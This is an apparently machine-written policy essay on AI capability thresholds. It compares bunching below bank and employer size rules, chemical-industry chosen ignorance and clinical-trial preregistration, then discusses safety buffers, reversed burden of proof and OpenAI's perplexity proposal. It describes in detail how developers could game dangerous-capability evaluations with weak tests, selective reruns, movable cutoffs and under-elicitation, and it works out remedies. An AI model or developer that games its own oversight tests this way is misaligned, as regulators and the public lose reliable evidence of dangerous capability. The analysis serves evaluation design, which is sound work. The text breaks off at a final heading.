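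Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, find that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, use the excess number of banks below each threshold to estimate the cost of compliance. They estimate that compliance costs a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year, but that only about $1 million of this is due to the $50 billion threshold itself.

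A 2019 reform then removed the $50 billion threshold for large banks and added thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares bank sizes before and after the change. Bunching below $50 billion decreased, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. Bunching appeared below $100 billion, where none had been noticeable before. This is strong evidence that the rules caused the bunching, although the numbers are small, with only four banks crossing $100 billion before the reform and five afterwards.

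Bunching was weaker at $250 billion than at $100 billion. The Cleveland Fed suggests this is because crossing $250 billion mostly tightens duties a bank already has, whereas crossing $100 billion adds new ones. A designer can therefore reduce avoidance by splitting a large obligation into several smaller steps.

Avoidance can also hurt the people a rule is meant to help. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) studies a 1995 reform that set different rules on lending to poorer areas for banks with more than $250 million in assets. Banks near the threshold slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications in those areas, and other banks didn't make up the difference.

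Firms have one less reason to avoid a threshold if brief crossings don't count, but the obligation then takes effect later. French firms had to exceed 50 employees for 12 months out of 36 before most duties applied, and a 2019 law extended the period to five consecutive years for some of those duties. Such a long delay would make little sense for AI, since a developer could release several generations of models in the meantime.

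### Chosen ignorance in the chemical industry

An employer almost always knows roughly how many people it employs, but a chemical company can sell a product for years without knowing whether it is toxic. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, argues that chemical makers avoided researching whether their products were toxic because that knowledge created liability. Somebody who sues over an illness generally has to show that the chemical can cause it, and the claim will probably fail if nobody has studied the question. A company that funds such a study may therefore produce evidence that can be used against it.

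This gives chemical makers an even stronger reason to stay ignorant than the AI developer in the four-quantity calculation. That developer's loss from shipping a dangerous model, L, was the same whether or not it had tested, but for a chemical maker, testing can raise L as well as lead to new regulation. Missing research doesn't prove that a company feared the results, though. It may have skipped toxicity studies because they cost money and rivals that sell the same chemical may benefit without paying.

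Early testing laws only partly dealt with the problem. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that exposure to it was substantial, before it could demand tests, so it often needed some data to justify asking for more. A 2016 amendment made it easier for the agency to order tests.

The European Union went further with its REACH regulation, in force since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must generally register it, with safety data, before selling it. A company without the data can be barred from selling the chemical, so it has much less reason to remain ignorant of the risks. But the company still supplies the data, which leaves room for weak tests. The amount of data required also rises in steps with tonnage, which creates new thresholds for companies to stay below.

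### Compute and revenue thresholds for AI

Lawmakers have mostly based AI thresholds on quantities that are easier to measure than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

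No one seems to have shown bunching below any of these lines, and it would be hard to show because there are few large models. If a smooth curve predicted four models just below a threshold and seven appeared, the excess would be proportionally larger than the one at 49 employees in the invented example, but chance alone would produce seven or more about 11% of the time. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) adds that careful statistics can protect against weak data but not against a wrong estimate of what would have happened without the rule. This estimate is especially doubtful for AI because typical training compute changes quickly, so a cluster just below 10^25 could be that year's usual size.

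Outsiders also often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. Garicano and colleagues simulated how errors in measured firm size blur a notch, and found that a typical error of a factor of about 1.6 made the notch almost impossible to see. Outside estimates of training compute are probably no more accurate than that, so a distortion as large as the one in France could go unnoticed.

For similar reasons, a model trained with less compute than its predecessor isn't evidence of avoidance. The developer may have found a more efficient method, wanted a model that was cheaper to run, or decided to use more compute on each answer instead. A hypothetical drop from 6 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^26 would still leave the new model above California's threshold. More convincing evidence would be a cluster of models that appeared just below a threshold after lawmakers announced it, as banks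 clustered just below $100 billion, or internal documents that gave the threshold as the reason for stopping training.

A developer that wanted to avoid a compute threshold could stop training early, train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or leave some of the computation out of its count. The French case suggests that the count needs particular attention, because changing a declared number is usually cheaper than changing the business. A law should therefore specify which training stages count, and inspectors should be able to check the developer's total against its computing records.

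Leading AI developers may not try to stay below a threshold. Alvero and colleagues note that banks far above a threshold don't shrink to get under it, because shrinking would cost them more than complying. The same applies to an AI company that needs ten times the compute limit to compete, or one with billions in revenue. Smaller developers near a threshold are more likely to avoid it.

Revenue is fairly easy to audit, and California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting the company. The larger problem is that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. Even without trying to avoid the threshold, a new company with almost no sales could train a very capable model and be subject only to the lighter duties.

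### Counting and eliciting

Compute and revenue thresholds are easier to enforce than capability triggers because outsiders with access to the right records can measure compute and revenue. Askenazy and colleagues could recalculate the size of French firms because employers had to record every worker for social security. Researchers studying banks could use regulatory filings.

A test shows only the capability that testers manage to elicit from a model, so a regulator that repeats a developer's test with better tools may get a higher score and still not know the model's full ability. The regulator could look for an unusual number of scores just below developers' cutoffs, but there are few comparable scores, and a developer can move its own cutoff. If the developer never ran the test, or ran only a weak version, investigators may find no accurate record of the model's ability.

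## Registering evaluations in advance, as clinical trials are

In medicine, the companies and researchers who ran clinical trials could decide which results to publish, and readers couldn't tell what they had left out. The main remedy was preregistration, which means recording a test plan and its decision rule before anyone knows the results. A developer that preregisters an evaluation can't quietly rerun the test until the score is low, or choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

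### Unpublished trials and switched outcomes

In 1979 Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results much more readily than negative ones. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own reviews of the trials that drug companies submit, so its records can reveal results that were never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these reviews with the published papers for 12 antidepressants, tested on 12,564 patients. According to the papers, 94% of the trials were positive, compared with 51% according to the FDA's analysis (American Medical News, 2008).

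So about 49 of every 100 trials did not clearly succeed. Only 6% of the published trials looked unsuccessful, so at most six of those 49 can have appeared in journals as failures. The other 43 or more either went unpublished or were published as successes.

Researchers can make a failed trial look like a success by changing its main outcome measure after they see the results. Suppose they test a useless drug on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one measure looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

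### How registration became binding

The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law then required registration for many trials of drugs and medical devices. It also required sponsors to post results, usually within a year of finishing.

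The journals' registration requirement affected only people who wanted to publish, so a company willing to leave a failed trial unpublished could ignore it. The law covered those companies too. AI developers publish their own system cards and don't need journals, so the pressure to register would have to come from a law, a safety framework or large customers.

### Evidence that registration changes results

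*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by the same American agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had registered before publication, only two (8%) did.

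This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin find some alternative explanations unlikely. For example, the later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested less promising treatments. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many probably registered when they were already under way.

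The trials' other outcomes provide better evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the old rate.

A register does little unless somebody compares the plans with the reports. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading journals, all of which had endorsed a common reporting standard. They found 58 trials misreported and wrote a correction letter for each. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the trial researchers had left out 354 outcomes that they had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without disclosing it, or about five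 of each per trial. COMPare didn't separate main outcomes from minor ones, so some of these changes may not have mattered much.

Results can also go unpublished. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main papers from 84 trials and found that 10 had not been published, even though they had chosen large trials because these rarely go unreported. A register can't force anyone to publish, but if an entry has a due date and no result, outsiders know which test to ask about.

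### A register entry for one capability evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model has crossed the novice bioweapons threshold. The table is a draft entry for one of the developer's tests, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. All details and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The first version saved after training run R7 ends, with its refusals trained away. Before testing, the developer adds a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Further training requires a new entry |
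| Tasks | 200 problems that outside specialists wrote and sealed |
| Elicitation | Literature search, biology software and extra training on 1,000 solved examples. The model gets five attempts at each problem and chooses one to submit |
| Token budget | 2 million per problem at first. The developer doubles it until the score rises by less than 3 points, up to a limit of 32 million |
| Number of runs | Five full runs at the final budget. The result is their average. The developer reports every run it starts and may restart one only after a logged technical failure |
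| Pass mark | 45%, the average score of trained technicians, measured beforehand |
| Decision rule | At 51% or more, the obligation applies. At 39% or less, the test counts as evidence that the model is below the threshold. In between, the developer must run a registered laboratory trial before release |
| Who may see the tasks | The specialists, the regulator and, once testing starts, the developer's evaluation team. Staff who train the model may not |
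| Results due | 14 days after the last run, and before staff use the model widely. If the developer cancels the test, it must explain why by a date fixed in the entry |
| Who checks | A named outside reviewer, who lists every difference between this entry and the final report |

The two cutoffs lie six points above and below the pass mark, roughly the margin needed for 95% confidence with 200 problems. The range between them lets the developer truthfully report an unclear result. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar rule. If its experiment gave neither a pass nor a clear negative, the researchers had to name what had prevented a verdict and what would resolve it.

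Without the rule on reporting every run, a developer could stop any run heading for a high score. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, prevents this by counting every audit that testers start, including incomplete ones, against a fixed allowance for statistical error. Reporting every run also stops a developer from publishing only its lowest score, as in the earlier ten-run example.

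The registration needs a separate line for the token budget because developers and testers rarely report it. *Evaluation Cards* found no maximum token setting for 95.6% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

Software can enforce some of these fields. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers' program refused to start a run if the plan differed at all from the version they had committed. When one of their 15 planned runs kept failing, they wrote down a stopping rule before the fifth attempt and then recorded the result as missing.

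### What is different about AI

A medical researcher can't collect data from patients who haven't enrolled yet, but an AI developer can test a finished model privately as often as it likes before registering an evaluation. It could see that the model scores 43% and then register a trigger threshold of 50%. The register would show that the developer filed its plan before the official run, but not whether it had already run the test privately.

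Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan before the model exists. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify which of a set of peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the true share was presumably zero. Some combinations of prompts and settings produced false positives anyway, and a dishonest researcher could have picked one of those. Across 20 models, about 73% of these set-ups stopped producing false positives on the next model released. The team then registered its own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next model. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced false positives on the previous model did not do so on the new one.

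A developer could do the same by registering its plan before training ends, as in the draft entry. The protection would probably be weaker, though, because successive models from one company resemble each other. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company's models separately, at least 50% of misleading set-ups still failed on the next model, but many tricks could carry over. For example, a token budget that is too small for this model will probably be too small for the next one.

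A public plan for a bioweapons test could teach attackers something or let the questions leak into training data. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* adds that even the gaps in a register could point a novice to dangerous topics, and that a registered study may reveal something if it is never published.

A sealed plan avoids most of this. The developer publishes only a hash of the plan, and an independent service records the time. Later the developer shows the full plan to a regulator, who recomputes the hash to check that nobody has changed the plan. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding request from someone building such a tool, describes a version with nine fields that anyone can verify offline. The request says this version proves only that the developer fixed the criteria first. It can't yet link the plan to evidence from the run.

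A developer could exploit sealing by filing twenty sealed plans, each with a different pass mark, and opening only the convenient one. To prevent this, the register should publish a numbered list of each developer's sealed entries, and the developer should have to open every entry to the regulator by its due date.

A third party also has to time-stamp the plan. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) explains that it uses "preregistered" to mean hashed in the researchers' own files, with no third party involved. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers drafted one plan while its run was in progress, though before they had read any results. Both papers disclose these practices, but a developer with money at stake might not.

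A developer may retrain or withdraw a model after registering a test of it. The plan can allow for this by saying exactly which versions qualify, so that an outsider could apply the rule. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, designed its tests on four models, reserved three others for the real experiment and named a replacement in advance. It later tested two Claude models, labelled those results exploratory and kept them out of the main totals.

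Test plans change too, often for good reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments, and few readers would check that many. One workable rule would let the developer add a better way to elicit the capability at any time, and count the higher score. If the developer wants to change the test in a way that makes the model more likely to fail, it would also have to run the original version and publish both scores.

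Writing a new plan for every upgrade would be slow, so a developer could register one standing plan for a family of models and add a short entry for each version. The paperwork needn't cause much delay, since the laboratory trial in the draft entry would take far longer than filling in the form. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

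### Proposals and early trials

PREP-Eval, the most detailed proposal so far, divides an evaluation into six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the results. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect data. At the end of the sixth, they file a report explaining every departure from the plan. Registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues prefer public registration where possible, because reviewers may ask for changes that a team that has secretly finished its tests can't easily make.

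Six cases illustrate the protocol, but five are studies that other people had already completed and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases therefore show that the forms can describe real evaluations, but they provide no evidence that registering would have changed the results.

Others have made the same recommendation in less detail. According to Carro and colleagues, one example is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026. Manifund reports that the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registries of frontier models, which would be a good place to keep sealed test plans.

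Hardly anyone seems to preregister evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a preregistration link, and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may slightly overstate the problem, because the project gathers most of its data automatically from sources that may never have asked for such a link. PRML examined 29 case studies from a Singapore government testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and could work out the decision rule in only three. PRML is promoting its own remedy, so somebody else should repeat the count. It also reports an objection from an assurance firm, which said that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If many firms do this, the main thing missing is a way for outsiders to check.

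Several research teams preregistered AI experiments in 2026, including most of the teams whose methods are described above. Among developers, Anthropic registered its two conditions for the creative-biology trial of Opus 4.6. These cases show that preregistration is practical. But nobody seems to have compared registered and unregistered tests of dangerous capabilities, so we can only guess at the size of the benefit from experience in medicine.

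### A weak plan, honestly followed

A developer can register a weak test, with one attempt per problem, a small token budget and no extra training, then follow the plan exactly and publish everything. The reviewer will find no differences between the plan and the report. In the earlier example, a model that failed the weak test still had about a 20% chance of having the capability, and registering the test doesn't change that figure. Registration may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

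This is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine because drug companies and AI developers usually want opposite results. A drug company usually needs to find an effect, so if it registers a trial too small to detect one, it will probably waste its money. An AI developer usually hopes not to find the capability it is testing for, and a weak test makes that result more likely. Medicine could rely on sponsors' own interests to keep most trials reasonably powerful, but a regulator can't rely on AI developers' interests in the same way.

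According to *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, registration also doesn't guarantee that a test measures the right thing, though it may encourage researchers to notice when their measure drifts away from what they care about.

It is best to catch a weak plan before the run, when it is still easy to change. The second version of the plan for *No Task Fails Every Time* settled five choices that the first had left open. A capability register could require a similar review and ask developers to show that their test detects the capability in models that have it. The developer might run the test on several models that experts already consider dangerous, or on password-locked models like those described earlier. If the test detected the capability in only four in ten of them, the reviewer could send the plan back. These models will never match the new one perfectly, and reviewers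 would need to keep up with new elicitation techniques to recognize a strong test.

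## Setting alert thresholds, safety buffers and the burden of proof

Even a strong, honestly reported test measures a model at one moment and with some error. A developer that waits for a score at the dangerous level will probably act too late, because the model may be more capable than its score suggests or may improve before the next test. Designers therefore add an alert threshold, a lower score that calls for closer testing or preparation. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the dangerous level.

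### How large the buffer should be

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its true ability reaches 60 on some biology test. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Three things could put a model closer to 60 than its latest score suggests:

- The developer expects its models to gain 10 points between one test and the next.
- A skilled attacker may get up to 8 points more out of the model than the testers did.
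- The score has a standard error of 4. About one time in 20, chance alone will put a score more than 1.65 standard errors, or 6.6 points, below the model's average.

Subtracting all three gives the alert threshold:

60 − 10 − 8 − 6.6 = 35.4.

Suppose a model has a true ability of 50 today and will reach 60 by the next test. If poor elicitation lowers its score today by the full 8 points, it will score 42 on average and still exceed the alert threshold of 35.4 about 95% of the time.

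Adding the terms is cautious because it assumes that poor elicitation and bad luck occur together. If the testers bring out the model's full ability, fewer than one such model in 5,000 will score below the alert. When errors are independent, statisticians usually add their squares and take the square root. Doing that here would reduce the combined allowance for elicitation and measurement from 14.6 points to 10.4 and raise the alert to 39.6. But a team that lacks a good technique will lack it on every run, so its shortfall isn't random. If the shortfall really is 8 points, an alert at 39.6 misses more than a quarter of models like the one above. Adding the terms seems better until a developer can show that its elicitation is strong.

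The calculation isn't cautious in one respect, because it uses an expected gain of 10 points and actual gains will often be larger. To allow for a gain of 18 points, the designer has to lower the alert threshold to 27.4.

A large buffer produces many false alarms. A model with a true ability of 36 could set off the alert more than half the time, although at the expected pace it would not reach 60 until the third test from now. Better testing reduces this problem, as the table shows.

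| Change (invented figures) | Expected gain | Elicitation shortfall | Measurement error | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 8 | 6.6 | 35.4 |
| Test twice as often | 5 | 8 | 6.6 | 40.4 |
| Halve the elicitation shortfall | 10 | 4 | 6.6 | 39.4 |
| Use four times as many questions | 10 | 8 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Do all three | 5 | 4 | 3.3 | 47.7 |

A developer that tests well can thus earn a higher alert threshold, which is a useful incentive. But a developer that estimates the three terms itself can also get a higher threshold by claiming that its elicitation is excellent. A designer could set generous default values and let the developer reduce them only with evidence, such as a comparison with outside testers' results on the same model.

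### Buffers that developers have used

Anthropic's early policy limited both the time and the growth in effective compute between tests. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, and a fourfold increase in it required a new test. Anthropic also built a buffer into the tests, so a model that set off a buffered test received the stricter protections even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

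METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the best, uses a similar retesting rule, but its first check takes much less work. The developer starts with public benchmarks in areas such as biology, hacking and programming. If a model reaches the alert score on any one of them, the developer must begin a fuller evaluation. It must repeat that evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. The six-month requirement is there to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning that need little extra compute.

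METR leaves the alert scores blank in its template, but says they should be well below those of human experts and leading models. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, it lists 38.4% for the average expert and 33% for OpenAI's o1. The template also asks developers to publish, for each danger, the scores below which they feel confident that a model is safe and the scores they would expect from a model that has the dangerous capability. This lets outsiders see the size of the buffer and notice if a later version of the policy shrinks it.

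Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, and Gemini 3 Pro had already reached some of these alert thresholds. An alert that has already gone off gives little warning about the next model, so the developer then needs a higher alert threshold or a harder test.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a policy in December 2026 that requires a buffer without giving its size. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by a Chinese technology news site, sets out its three levels:

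- At L1, the model is weaker than the best models whose weights are already public. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.
- At L2, it matches or beats those models but is behind the global frontier. DeepSeek must compare its risks with the company's "red lines", apply strict safeguards and get explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without safeguards.
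- At L3, the model is at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and it must record this internally.

The L3 rule puts the burden of proof on DeepSeek, which matters because nobody can recall published weights. But "sufficient" could mean almost anything, and an internal record doesn't help outsiders check whether DeepSeek has met the standard. The levels also depend on what rivals have released. If a rival published the weights of a dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall to L1. This makes some sense because the weaker model would add little to what attackers already had, but it would let several developers gradually release more dangerous models together.

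### Why a buffer can't replace good tests

A low alert threshold helps only if the tests can notice when a model passes it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* offers a simple model of this. It places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and takes the highest level that any test reveals as the estimate of how dangerous an AI model is. The tests have a sensitivity, k, which is the rate at which they detect danger along the scale. If k is constant, the chance that a model at level y has not set off an alert at level a is

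e^(−k(y − a)).

In the paper's first illustration, the threshold is at 5 and the AI model's danger rises by one point per period. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing 0.5 periods late on average. Tests with a quarter of that sensitivity detect it 1.5 periods late on average, and miss it altogether in just under 10% of cases. If testing drops off sharply above level 6, the less sensitive tests miss about 40% of crossings and the more sensitive ones about 10%. If the threshold is above the point where testing drops off, even the more sensitive tests miss more than 80% of crossings.

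These results fit k values of 2 and 0.5, which can be used to compare buffers. Suppose the dangerous level is 5 and the alert is at 3. By the time a model becomes dangerous, the stronger tests will have set off the alert 98% of the time, and the weaker ones 63% of the time. To match the stronger tests, the weaker ones would need a buffer of 8 points, which no alert threshold in this model can provide because only 5 points lie below the dangerous level.

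A developer that puts nearly all its effort into tests above the dangerous level may eventually confirm that a model has crossed it, but will have little warning beforehand. The paper recommends balancing tests near the models' current ability with tests for more severe dangers.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. It also assumes that tests at different levels detect problems independently. In practice, one weakness, such as a small token budget, could make every test miss the same problem, so a real developer's chance of missing a crossing may be higher than the formula's estimate.

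### Why the alert should cost little

If the full obligation applies at the alert threshold, a safety buffer only lowers the capability level at which the obligation begins. The developer still has a reason to avoid triggering the alert, and that reason may be stronger than it would be without the buffer, because more models will reach the lower threshold.

In the running example from the decision model, testing honestly cost 22 and not testing cost 12 (invented figures, in millions of dollars). Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being over the dangerous level, as before, and a 50% chance of being over the alert. If the alert brings the full obligation of 100, honest testing costs 2 + 0.5 × 100 = 52, and the developer saves 40 by not testing. If the alert brings only a closer test that costs 5 and gives the right answer, honest testing costs

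2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24.5.

The developer then saves 12.5 by not testing, compared with 10 without any alert. A cheap alert therefore still weakens the incentive to test, but by less than an expensive one would. Banks likewise bunched less at thresholds that mostly tightened existing duties.

Staff also have less reason to explain away an alert if it has minor consequences. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* lists motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. Developers may dismiss early warnings as false positives, then run new tests designed to justify the dismissal. Specifying the follow-up test in advance would make this harder.

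The follow-up also needs a deadline, or a developer could respond to every alert by starting an evaluation that never ends. Under METR's template, the developer halts frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the fuller evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. Four weeks may be too short for a laboratory trial, but a rule could allow more time for slow tests and restrict the model's use while they run.

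### Treating an untested model as over the line

A designer can also reverse the usual default, so that an untested model counts as over the threshold. The table shows the effect in the running example, leaving out the alert.

| Developer's choice (invented figures, $ millions) | Untested counts as below | Untested counts as over |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 12 | 100 |
| Honest test | 22 | 22 |
| Weak test that always passes | 14 | 14 |

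Skipping the test now triggers the obligation, so it costs 100 and makes no sense. But a developer can still run a test that no model would fail. This costs 14, which is 2 more than skipping the test used to cost. The best form of avoidance therefore saves 8 compared with honest testing, down from 10. Avoidance has mostly shifted from skipping tests to running weak ones.

This is still progress, because a weak test leaves a record that outsiders can examine. But the rule must say what counts as a test. If the thorough test from the earlier calculation were the minimum, weakening it would save only 0.8. Penalties and inspections can deter developers from passing off a weak test as a strong one.

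METR's template sets a demanding standard of this kind. To rule out a capability, the developer must find a task that any model with the capability could almost certainly do, and show that its model can't do it. The developer has to try as hard to get the model to succeed as an attacker who had stolen the weights might, using harmful fine-tuning, the best tools and, if it helps, several copies of the model working together. If the developer can't produce reasonably strong evidence that the capability is absent, it must apply the safeguards or halt development and deployment until it can.

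That last rule reverses the default for unclear results as well as for missing tests. OpenAI acted on a similar principle when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold. Without this principle, a developer could avoid the trigger by running tests that never settle the question. But the principle also raises the cost of honest testing. Suppose that an honest test fails to clear one in ten of the models that are below the threshold. In the running example, this adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 to the cost of honest testing, which rises to 30. A weak test that always passes still costs 14, so it now saves 16 instead of 8. Putting the burden of proof on developers without checking the quality of their tests could therefore make weak tests more attractive.

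Another objection is that the reversed default could overburden small developers with expensive obligations for models that nobody thinks are dangerous. Cheap first-stage tests largely solve this problem. Under METR's template, a developer can keep a model out of the fuller process if it scores below every alert line and has no special training on chemical or biological data. The objection is stronger at the frontier, where even an honest developer may eventually be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities. The rule then works like a general requirement for safeguards on advanced models. That may be the right outcome, but lawmakers and developers should expect it when they adopt the rule.

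### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

All these buffers depend on capability tests, which are sensitive to elicitation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based partly on perplexity, a more general measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen before. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

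The table gives OpenAI's figures. The last column converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
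| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass shared limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to the tools that now monitor models' written reasoning. A later statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, so the burden of proof would again be on them.

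Perplexity has advantages as the basis for an alert. Developers can measure it before they add tools or train a model for particular tasks, and a tester can't worsen the result by allowing the model fewer attempts. It may also give some warning of capabilities that nobody has written a test for.

But perplexity has a serious gap as a capability threshold. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would also create a new notch, since a developer could stop just short of the limit and put its effort into later stages of training.

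Sizing a buffer would be difficult too. Nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values, so nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Perplexity also has an unknown floor above zero, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that floor, so a buffer of 0.05 might be ample at one point on the scale and too small at another. OpenAI's figures also fell unusually fast in 2026, so a buffer based on the earlier pace would have been too small.

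The proposal is also hard to verify. OpenAI measured the published figures on its own internal code. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, relays TechCrunch's point that third parties can't check them. A partial exception, also reported by thezvi, is that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way. But Microsoft was testing its own model, so this didn't confirm OpenAI's scores. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called the access a special case. He suggested that companies may need to measure predictions per byte of text, because most of them divide text into tokens differently.

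A developer could avoid a limit by choosing text that is harder to predict, which would make its model look less capable. An outside body would therefore have to choose the text and keep it secret.

Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI later said in a statement that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor models, but it gave no pass mark.

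For now, perplexity looks more useful as an alert than as a capability threshold. If a new base model reached an agreed perplexity, a rule could require its developer to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests on the finished model, with its reasoning and tools switched on. A separate rule would still need to require those tests when later training or better tools made a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

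## Building safeguards early so that crossing a threshold costs less

An alert threshold gives a developer some time before a model becomes dangerous. If the developer uses that time to build the safeguards it may soon need, crossing the threshold will be less of a setback, so it will have less to gain from running a weak test or skipping the test.

### What a lower cost changes

In the running example, the model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, and the developer loses 60 if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Suppose most of the obligation's cost, K = 100, is delay while engineers build safeguards from scratch, and starting that work early cuts K to 40.

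| Developer's choice (invented figures, $ millions) | K = 100 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 12 | 12 |
| Honest test | 22 | 10 |
| Weak test that always passes | 14 | 14 |

Honest testing becomes the cheapest choice, and the developer starts to prefer better tests. With K at 100, the developer's cost was 21.2 with a test that catches nine in ten capable models and 17.2 with one that catches four in ten. With K at 40, the cost is 10.4 with the better test and 12.4 with the weaker one. Once protecting a dangerous model costs less than releasing it unprotected, the developer gains by learning that the model is dangerous.

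This works only if the safeguards are effective. The example assumes they remove the whole loss of 60. If they remove less than five-sixths of it, the option with the smallest total loss is once again not to test.

The table also leaves out the cost of the early work. For a single model, preparing lowers the cost of the developer's cheapest option from 12 to 10, so a developer that counts only its own costs would spend at most 2 on it. Preparing is worth more if the same safeguards protect several models. Suppose four successive models have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of being over the threshold. Testing none of them costs 120, and testing them all honestly with the safeguards ready costs 88, so preparing is worth up to 32, but the work may cost more than that. A rule can instead require the safeguards by a fixed date, which a developer can't postpone by testing badly.

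### Anthropic's classifiers

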